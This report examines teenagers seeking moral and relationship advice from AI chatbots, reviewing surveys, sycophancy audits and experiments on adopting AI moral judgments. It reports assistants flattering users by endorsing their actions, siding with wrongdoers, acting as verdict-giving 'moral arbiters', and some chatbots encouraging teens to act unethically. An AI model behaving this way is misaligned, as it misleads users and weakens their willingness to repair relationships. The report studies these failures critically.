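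The researchers then picked one topic on which each teenager had asked a chatbot for advice, and asked who else the teenager had consulted about it. In the US, 72 percent had also asked a parent or guardian and 68 percent a friend or peer. The figures were similar in Brazil (73 and 64 percent) and lower in France (55 and 56 percent). So at most 28 percent of the American advice-seekers and 44 percent of the French had asked neither a parent nor a friend. The true shares could be much smaller, since the report does not give the number who asked both.

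AI advice seems to add to conversations with people more than it replaces them, but the report combines five topics, including physical health and career planning, and gives no separate figures for relationships. About four in ten of the Americans had also asked a doctor, which few would do about a quarrel. Teenagers might ask their parents about a rash or a college application but not tell them that a friend had betrayed a secret.

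The answers also don't show what happened in those conversations. If Maya goes to Leo after an assistant has told her she did nothing wrong, she may tell him her conclusion instead of asking what he thinks. A survey would still count this as consulting a friend. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl told the researchers that she had ChatGPT write her replies to a boy she liked because she could not talk to him properly, so she was still in touch with him but no longer finding the words herself.

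Common Sense Media asked young people whom they would turn to first if they had the choice. For feelings or personal problems, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent an AI chatbot. For schoolwork, 23 percent chose a chatbot, so the preference depends on the kind of help they need. However, their first choice isn't always available. A parent may be asleep, and the friend Maya would normally ask has stopped speaking to her.

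Gallup's researchers say their data do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships. Gault reports Gallup's finding that young people's digital friendships complemented their in-person ones instead of replacing them, but those digital friends were other people, not AI. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

### What daily users say

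In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, teenagers who use chatbots every day made up 36 percent of the American sample, 46 percent of the Brazilian sample and about 20 percent of the French sample. These daily users were much more likely than less frequent users to find a chatbot easier to deal with than a person. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with each statement, with daily users first.

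| Statement | US | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the chatbot is easier or more comfortable than with a real person | 65 / 36 | 66 / 44 | 52 / 36 |
| I feel more comfortable asking a chatbot for help than another person | 60 / 27 | 63 / 43 | 49 / 27 |
| I feel the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions | 49 / 18 | 53 / 30 | 33 / 18 |

A teenager who finds chatbots easier to talk to has a motive to use them in place of people, but this doesn't show that teenagers have done so. Chatbots' manner helps explain why they are easier. Over two-thirds of the Americans described a chatbot they used often as warm, and about three-quarters or more as nonjudgmental. Maya's classmates might be neither if she asked them about the secret. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey in 11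 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the adolescents and young adults who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is less striking than it sounds, because most people probably have a relative who is harder to confide in than a diary.

The third statement in the table comes closest to measuring whether young people are becoming less inclined to judge for themselves. But it does not specify which decisions, so a teenager could have been thinking of what to wear or whether to forgive a friend. "Consult" is also vague, since it could mean checking a decision already made or asking for one. The result therefore does not show that half of American daily users cannot decide anything important without a chatbot, which would be alarming.

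Common Sense Media's respondents sound more independent. Seventy-seven percent of AI users, and 65 percent of daily users, agreed that they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI. The two results are compatible, because someone can attempt an answer first and still feel uneasy until a chatbot confirms it. That would be better for moral development than never attempting an answer, but it could still leave a young person with little confidence in her own judgment.

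The Lab's percentages are uncertain for several reasons. Its respondents came from a commercial survey panel, not a random sample of teenagers, and more than half of the Brazilians attended private schools. All the statements in the table are worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with any statement would raise every figure. In the US, 46 percent of daily users agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person, which is hard to believe if they meant it literally. The researchers did remove people who failed attention checks. They also found that American boys sought advice from chatbots more often than girls on every topic, whereas McClain and colleagues, using a random sample, found that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks.

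Google sponsored the survey, and its lead researcher, David Bickham, has done paid consulting for the company. These ties are a reason for caution about the reassuring results, such as the large share of teenagers who also asked their parents. They matter less for the results on reliance, because Google had no obvious interest in exaggerating how much teenagers rely on AI.

### Does heavy use isolate teenagers, or do isolated teenagers use AI more?

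Young people who use AI more are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54 percent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower (7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for those who never used AI). Gallup likewise found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend.

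Common Sense Media found that 54% of teenagers who use AI daily are lonely, compared with 33% of other teenagers. This difference could arise even if AI doesn't draw teenagers away from their friends or make them lonely, because lonely teenagers may be more likely to become daily users. For example, if 87 of 200 teenagers are lonely before any of them has used AI, and 54 of those 87 become daily users along with 46 of the other 113, then 54 of the 100 daily users are lonely, as are 33 of the 100 others. These percentages match the survey's, but in this example the whole difference comes from who chose to use AI every day.

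Researchers call this selection, and other answers in the survey make it plausible. Among AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 48 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31 percent of those who did not find it hard at all. A chatbot was the first choice for such problems for 14 percent of young people who often felt lonely and 3 percent of those who hardly ever or never did. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy told the Digital Wellness Lab that he asked AI for help because his parents worked a lot and he had no friends. AI probably replaced little conversation for him, since he had few people to talk to.

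Selection and displacement could also reinforce each other. A lonely boy might turn to an assistant because nobody else is available, get used to it, and then make less effort when a possible friend comes along. A third factor, such as moving to a new school, could cause both loneliness and heavy use. All these explanations predict that lonely teenagers will be overrepresented among heavy users, so surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between them. Both Common Sense Media and Gallup's researchers acknowledge this limitation.

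A better study would follow the same teenagers for a year or more, repeatedly measuring both their AI use and their conversations with people. If heavy AI users in the autumn had fewer conversations by spring than lighter users who started with the same number, that would point to displacement. If teenagers who had few conversations in the autumn became heavier AI users by spring, that would suggest selection. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey, but with new participants each time, so the survey can show whether young people in general are changing but not what happened to particular heavy users.

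Even following the same people would not completely rule out a third factor, such as a family breakup midway through the year. An experiment could rule it out by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers to stop taking personal problems to AI for a month. Everyone would keep a short diary of their quarrels and dilemmas, noting whom they talked to about each one and whether they had already made up their minds. Many teenagers might well agree, since 80 percent of the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey said going a month without any AI would be not too hard or not hard at all.

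Such a study should also examine differences between adolescents, not just the average. A teenager who talks over ten problems a month with friends would lose little practice in arguing about right and wrong by taking one of them to an assistant instead, while a teenager who has only one such conversation a month would lose all of it.

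## What do assistants say when asked who is in the right?

If Maya discusses the secret only once, and with an assistant, the reply matters a lot. It will probably read well, since people who compare AI moral advice with a professional ethicist's tend to rate it at least as highly. But assistants also tend to take the asker's side, which is hard to notice when rating advice about a stranger's problem.

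### As good as a newspaper ethicist

Danica Dillion and her colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. Some of the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and some from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters thought GPT-4o's advice was more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and saw no significant difference in nuance.

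Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made a similar comparison with the older GPT-4. They chose 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the model's release, so that it could not repeat answers from its training data. They also gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that raters could not identify the source by its style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and 17 experts, who were academics and clergy. On average, the raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose between paired answers, they picked the AI's 57 percent of the time. The 11 experts who made these choices picked the AI's 55.5 percent of the time, but with so few experts, that preference could easily be due to chance.

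Advice of this standard could be valuable to a teenager who has nobody else to ask, but high ratings don't show that the advice is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Readers may also mistake good prose for good reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the styles, but Meincke's co-author Christian Terwiesch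 told Scientific American that a persuasive writer can persuade people that the advice is good.

The raters also had no stake in the answer, since they were reading a carefully written letter about somebody else's problem. Maya would be typing her own account of a quarrel she is part of, and probably hoping for a particular reply. An assistant could do well on Appiah's letters and still serve her badly if it accepts her version of events or tells her what she hopes to hear.

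### When the wording decides the answer

A good adviser should also give the same advice however the question is put. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and a range of AI models responded to realistic moral dilemmas. The models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, a preference known as omission bias, and did so more strongly than people did. In a follow-up experiment with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which the human participants did not. Rewording a question could therefore reverse these models' advice.

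Suppose Maya knows which classmate spread the secret further and is deciding whether to tell her friend who it was. A model with this fault might answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", and it could give sensible reasons for either answer. Maya would ask only one of the questions, so she would never see the contradiction.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both faults also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas. The preference for inaction could matter a good deal to a teenager, because apologising, owning up and standing up for someone all require action. But that preference may not extend to small acts such as an apology, which most people would recommend without hesitation.

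Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of AI models do not hold up. Sensitivity to labels is a bigger problem for researchers than for Maya, who is unlikely to label her options when she asks for advice.

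Companies have since released newer models, which may not have these faults. Large audits published in 2026 looked at how readily assistants side with the user, so they do not show whether current models still lean towards "no" or inaction. Researchers still take the risk seriously. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which put dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude through their ordinary websites, included additional checks for bias from the order and labels of the options. Maya could make a rough check of her own by asking the opposite question in a new conversation.

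### Taking the asker's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Most earlier tests measured agreement with factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured approval of the user's actions. An assistant can disagree with a user and still flatter her by approving of what she did. For example, Maya might write that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant might reply that she did what was right for her.

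The team audited 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used another AI model to sort the replies into those that explicitly approved of the user's action, those that explicitly disapproved, and those that did neither. A model's endorsement rate is the number of approvals divided by approvals and disapprovals together. The audit used three sets of material:

- For 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people's endorsement rate was 39 percent, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
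- The researchers took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, the voters had found against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.
- The models approved of 47 percent of 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

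Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the three gaps between models and humans, which were 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. It cannot be a ratio covering all three sets, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. If the gaps are in percentage points, models approved of the user's action in about 87 percent of the advice cases in which they took a side, more than twice the human rate.

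A typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the result for requests "in which they took a side" covers less than a third of them. In the Reddit cases, a model choosing at random would side with the writer half the time, so the 51 percent result shows that models often miss wrongdoing that a crowd agrees on, but not that they favour the user. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence of favouritism.

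The researchers then tested how such approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. They registered their plans for all three in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, wrote a message to the other person, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to mend things. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not.

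The table shows the estimated difference that an approving reply made compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
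| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair here means apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants' messages to the other person were consistent with the ratings. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

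The rows on quality and trust give reason to doubt the comparisons with Appiah. If people think better of advice because it takes their side, a teenager's satisfaction with an assistant's advice is a poor guide to whether it helped her. The same preference could affect how companies build assistants, since they train models partly on users' ratings and want users to return.

Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the adviser was an AI significantly changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but its approval influenced them about as much when they thought it was an AI. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Some participants called a model "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view.

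The participants in all three experiments were adults living in the United States, with an average age of 38, so the results do not show how a 15-year-old would respond. The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The table therefore compares approval with disapproval, and part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Participants reported their intentions straight after a single exchange, and some might have apologised a week later anyway.

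In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them a weaker wish to apologise was not a mistake. The imagined conflicts are more informative because Reddit voters had already judged that the person participants imagined being was in the wrong. But these conflicts are also more artificial, and their effects may be larger partly because people change their minds more easily about an imagined quarrel than a real one.

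### Compared with whom?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human comparison. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real relationships, where they flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less agreeable assistant might seem less empathetic and less useful.

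In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single group of people is the right comparison, since people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often expect AI to be neutral, and they got similar results with online crowdworkers. They leave open whether people close to the user would side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

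Meng's objection has some merit in Maya's case, because she would otherwise ask a friend or a parent, not a panel of strangers. A loyal friend might well tell her she did nothing wrong, and the second experiment suggests that this would affect her about as much as the same words from an AI. But Maya knows her friends are on her side and can allow for that. She may not think to allow for bias in an assistant she believes is impartial.

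### The person who is missing

Sycophancy matters for learning because it can leave out the other person's side of a quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were significantly less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. The Decoder describes two chats from the study, both about someone who had not invited a sibling to a family event. One model validated the decision, while the other raised the sibling's perspective and encouraged the user to reflect.

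Leo's questions made Maya give up the excuse that she had only told one person. If she had asked an assistant and it had replied "It sounds like you were careful about who you told," she could have kept that excuse. She also would not have heard an opposing view, which seems to help moral reasoning mature, according to research on peer discussion.

The assistant also has only Maya's account, not her friend's, and even an honest account leaves things out. Maya may not know that her friend had told nobody else, or that the girl Maya confided in had bullied the friend the year before. An assistant that disapproved of Maya without asking about any of this would flatter her less, but she would still learn nothing more about her friend.

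Myra Cheng, who led the study, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Her experiments measured the effects of single conversations, so they do not test this. They do show how an assistant could deprive someone of a chance to practise those skills.

### Verdicts in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people use assistants outside the laboratory, where researchers don't choose the topic. They used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, including those in which users let the assistant make moral judgments for them.

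In some of these, Claude acted as what the researchers call a moral arbiter. It described partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared users' actions right or wrong, and told users to leave or block someone. In some disputes it divided the blame by percentages. It most often judged other people in the user's life, followed by the user's own behaviour. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and they rarely challenged the answer.

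Severe cases, in which someone systematically handed over moral judgment to the assistant, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder problems were more common when people discussed their personal lives. Classifiers found at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

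These figures measure only the risk of harm. The researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values, but they could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They did find about 50 cases in which people regretted sending messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached. Some said, "It wasn't me." Maya might feel the same about an apology that an assistant wrote for her.

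The classifiers' accuracy is hard to judge. Their ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could rate a harmless conversation as mildly risky and still count as accurate.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked more directly at sycophancy. In a sample of conversations from March and April 2026, the company found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back, at 18 percent compared with 9 percent when they did not. This is a particular problem when someone asks about a quarrel, because a user who dislikes the first verdict can keep arguing until she gets a different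 one.

The two audits measured different things, so the rate of 25 percent isn't necessarily reassuring beside Cheng and colleagues' results. Cheng's team counted explicit approval as a share of the replies that took a side. Anthropic used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. Its audit also included conversations in which Claude took no side.

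Sycophancy seems to respond to training. Anthropic created practice conversations based on the ways users push back, and trained newer models on them. It then tested the models on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company acknowledges that other changes between the two models may have contributed. It also evaluated its own models, using Claude models as graders, although it had little to gain from publishing the 25 percent figure.

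Neither study is about teenagers, since Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18. Hinduja and Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 18.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to act unethically or illegally, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. Such encouragement is more serious than flattery, and 13-year-olds were more likely to report it than older teenagers.

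It is unclear whether the 18.7 percent is a share of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) treats it as a share of users, while Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes the survey's overall figure for harm both ways. About 60 percent of the sample had used a chatbot. If the figure covers only users, about 11 percent of all US teenagers have had this experience. If it covers everyone, nearly a third of users have.

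The survey relied on teenagers' memories of what chatbots wrote. Most of the users had turned to chatbots for entertainment and more than a third for romantic companionship, so some may have been remembering a character in a story who proposed a robbery. But chatbots could also have encouraged some of them outside a story, and the audit by Cheng and colleagues suggests how. For example, a boy might say he is thinking of forging his father's signature on a school form, and the model might approve. He could then accurately report that the chatbot encouraged him, even though the idea was his.

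### Could everyone end up with the same views?

Teenagers have always taken moral opinions from parents, teachers and friends, who disagree with one another. Millions of teenagers now use the same few assistants. If those assistants tend to give the same answer to a moral question, they could make young people's views more alike.

Some evidence suggests that models have moral leanings, and that these can change when a company updates them. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares successive versions of ChatGPT on two famous ethical dilemmas and finds that the newer version's advice was more utilitarian, giving more weight to the total good an act would do and less to individual rights. The paper also suggests a feedback loop, in which models pick up a moral leaning from what people write and pass it back to them as advice. This is plausible, but two dilemmas are limited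 evidence. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested shared the same preference for inaction and for answering "no".

The shared view might also be culturally narrow. Scientific American reports that Dillion and her colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI models' moral views matched those of non-Western populations less well. A teenager whose family puts loyalty to relatives above personal choice could therefore get advice that treats her family's values as unusual.

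The size of the effect would depend on how many people ask and how many accept the answer. Suppose 1,000 teenagers are evenly divided over whether it is wrong to pass on a secret to one trusted person, and 200 of them, also evenly divided, ask an assistant that always says it is wrong. If 50 of the 100 who disagreed change their minds, the split becomes 550 to 450. That is a modest shift, but the same assistant would also be answering their other moral questions.

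Sycophancy could have the opposite effect. If Maya and her friend each describe the quarrel to the same assistant, it may tell each of them that she is in the right, leaving them further apart than before. Assistants could make teenagers' general opinions more alike while making their particular quarrels harder to settle. Both effects are predictions, and both depend on how readily young people adopt what an assistant tells them.

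## Do people adopt the moral judgments an AI gives them, and are adolescents more open to it?

Adults tend to shift their moral judgments part of the way towards an AI's advice, about as far as they shift them for a human adviser. The experiments showing this did not test adolescents, so any claim that teenagers are more open to such advice has to draw on research into other kinds of influence.

### Measuring how far someone moves

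To measure the effect of advice, researchers can ask for an answer both before and after it. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Maya rates the wrongness of passing on the secret as 3 on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 9 (extremely wrong). An assistant rates it 7, and she changes her answer to 5. She has moved two of the four points between her first answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her 3, and 1 if she had adopted the 7. If Leo started at 6 and moved to 6.5 after the same advice, he would also score 0.5, because he moved half of the one point between his first answer and the advice.

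The measure shows how far Maya moved but not why. She might have been persuaded by the assistant's reasons, or she might have deferred to it. The measure also misses the influence of an assistant that agrees with her. If she answers 3 and the assistant agrees, the formula divides by zero, even though the agreement could make her much surer of herself, as it did the participants in the sycophancy experiments.

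Most experiments on moral advice from AI do not allow this calculation, because some researchers asked for a judgment only after the advice and others had the AI recommend an option without giving a number. Both groups could still detect influence by giving different people opposite advice and comparing their answers.

### Opposite advice from the same chatbot

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It generated arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

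A week later, they showed these replies to people in the United States who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant read one reply for or against the sacrifice, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser.

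In both versions, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the reply had argued for it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's answer. It made little difference whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT.

Afterwards, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right. If 60 out of 100 people approve after advice in favour, and 40 out of 100 approve after advice against, the advice could have decided the answer for as few as 20 in every 100. But the researchers also worked out what judgments participants thought they would have made without advice. These should have been similar in both groups, because the advice was assigned at random. Instead, they differed almost as much as the actual judgments did, so some people had apparently mistaken the chatbot's view for their own. Only 67 percent thought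 the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people took in. But these people had probably paid more attention to the advice, so its effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

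### Do the reasons matter?

Participants might have found the arguments in ChatGPT's replies convincing. *Justification optional* (2026), by the same three researchers, tested this with 1,269 people. Everyone read about a single dilemma in which someone could sacrifice one life to save others, then saw a recommendation either with or without a short justification. The researchers again attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a human.

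People did not accept reasoned advice more readily than unreasoned advice, whichever source they believed it came from. As in the first experiment, nobody gave an answer before the advice and there was no group without advice, so the results do not show how much any individual's judgment changed.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in which British adults considered dilemmas closer to everyday life. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

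In the first experiment, 189 people judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read altruistic advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more altruistic than those who read selfish advice. The supposed philosopher had no more influence than the AI, although participants rated him as more reliable.

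The second experiment tested whether an AI's reputation matters. The 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma, then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI that the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version advised someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three potted plants. Participants rated it far lower than the useful version. They all then received the same sensible advice about their original dilemma from the version they had used.

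AdviceAI's record made no detectable difference to how much its advice moved people. Selfish advice moved them by an estimated 18 points or so, whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points when it came from the useful version and 11 when it came from the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance. Altruistic advice may have had less effect partly because most people already leaned that way. In the third experiment, the average first answer was around 25, which left only 25 points to move towards altruism but 75 towards selfishness. Weight of advice would have allowed for this, because it measures how far people move as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice.

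In the third experiment, all 663 participants used the useful version and then received selfish advice, which came in three forms:

- **Good reasons.** The advice gave the same arguments as before, such as that your uncle would understand and the extra $100 could pay for something useful.
- **No reasons.** It recommended selling the laptop for more money, then repeated the facts of the dilemma in neutral words so that the text was about as long.
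- **Absurd reasons.** It argued that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

People who read good reasons and people who read none both moved towards the selfish option, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Their combined average fell from 25.3 to 16.9. If we treat the advice as a recommendation of −50, the far end of the scale, the weight of advice is about 0.11. This figure is rough, because it uses group averages and the advice may have been less extreme than −50, but it suggests that most people changed their answers little or not at all.

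People who read absurd reasons for acting selfishly ended up about 7 points more altruistic than they had started. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this. They tested only selfish advice, so it is unclear whether absurd arguments for kindness would make people more selfish.

They conclude that people defer to an AI's advice if it "seems good enough". On this view, Maya would check an assistant's reply for obvious nonsense. If she found none, she would shift her judgment somewhat towards the assistant's without weighing the arguments.

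The evidence for this is suggestive, but it does not rule out that reasons had some effect. Judging by the reported averages, people moved about 10 points after good reasons and 7 after none, and an experiment of this size could miss a real difference of 3 points. The arguments were also obvious, such as that $300 is more than $200, so people who read only the recommendation may have thought of the reasons themselves. A reason that Maya had not considered, such as that her friend had told nobody else, might have more effect than one she already knew.

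Participants who read good reasons were more likely than the others to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers did not shift detectably more than those of people who had read none. This result and the 80 percent in the first ChatGPT experiment are reasons not to rely on what teenagers tell researchers about how an assistant has influenced them.

### Advice as a way out

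If neither the reasons nor the source matters much, people may follow the advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma, as *Justification optional* suggests. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), also attributes the influence to the dilemma itself rather than to the chatbot's ability to argue.

Dilemmas are unpleasant because every option has a downside. If Maya tells her friend which classmate spread the secret further, she betrays the classmate, and if she keeps quiet, she hides something from her friend again. A recommendation lets her stop going back and forth, and it may also let her share the blame. Any adviser could offer this relief, but an assistant is available at midnight and will answer questions about almost anything.

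This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from their results and did not test it. They did not ask participants whether the advice came as a relief. Some participants may have followed it because they thought the researchers expected them to. Others may have sensibly treated the adviser's opinion as weak evidence about the right answer.

The experiments by Landes and colleagues only partly fit the idea that people follow advice as a way out of an agonising decision. Selling a laptop is hardly agonising, but the advice still influenced people. If they had only wanted a way out, advice backed by squirrels would have influenced them as much as any other advice, and it did not. People seem to require at least that the advice is not ridiculous.

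Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same recommendation, without reasons, on easy and hard questions. If people use advice to escape a hard choice, it should influence them more when they are torn, even after accounting for their weaker initial opinions, and it should make them feel better. Testing adolescents this way would help show whether an assistant mainly influences their answers to idle questions or the decisions that trouble them most.

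### A case in which reasons did matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. The team, from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors give obviously wrong answers to see whether the one real participant will go along. They tested 165 participants, with an average age of 28, on 18 moral dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem.

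One group of participants joined a video call with six actors. A second group heard answers from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI chose an option that most people would reject.

According to the researchers, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. In interviews, participants who had heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or not fully trained. Some who had heard reasons thought the AI knew more about morality than they did.

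The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because the kind of advice was different. Plenty of people would sell the laptop for $300, so a recommendation to do so needs little justification. An adviser that keeps choosing options most people reject may seem broken unless it gives reasons. If so, an assistant's reasons would matter most when its verdict surprises the person who asked.

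But the paper's measure of conformity is confusing. The researchers treat participants as conforming more when their answers are closer to a set of "predicted" answers, but they also say that the predicted answers came from the control group. Taken literally, this would mean that the people who answered most like those under no influence had conformed most. The paper also describes the scripted answers as favouring moral rules in one place and as pulling people away from such rules in another. It does not report a test of whether the AI groups conformed more than the control group. These problems make it weak evidence against the two larger studies.

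Its most useful result does not depend on that measure. Participants gave each answer aloud and also entered it on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 3 percent or less in the two AI groups. People apparently pretended to agree with the actors but saw little need to do so with an AI. People who say they agree with an AI may therefore be more likely to mean it than people who say they agree with another person.

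### Less trust, similar influence

People often say they would prefer moral advice from a human. In an experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people who read a dilemma from The Ethicist without any advice said they would choose a human adviser over an AI 73 percent of the time. Another group read advice from both, labelled by source, and judged the human's advice more useful only 53 percent of the time. Seeing good advice probably weakened the preference for a human, although the two groups answered slightly different questions.

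This reluctance does not reliably protect people from influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), Scott Claessens and colleagues studied 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but they still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice. They adjusted more when the advice was deontological, meaning it put duties and rules before the best overall outcome. The result therefore seems to hold well beyond Britain and the United States, although the study is not fully independent of the British experiments because Jim Everett worked on both.

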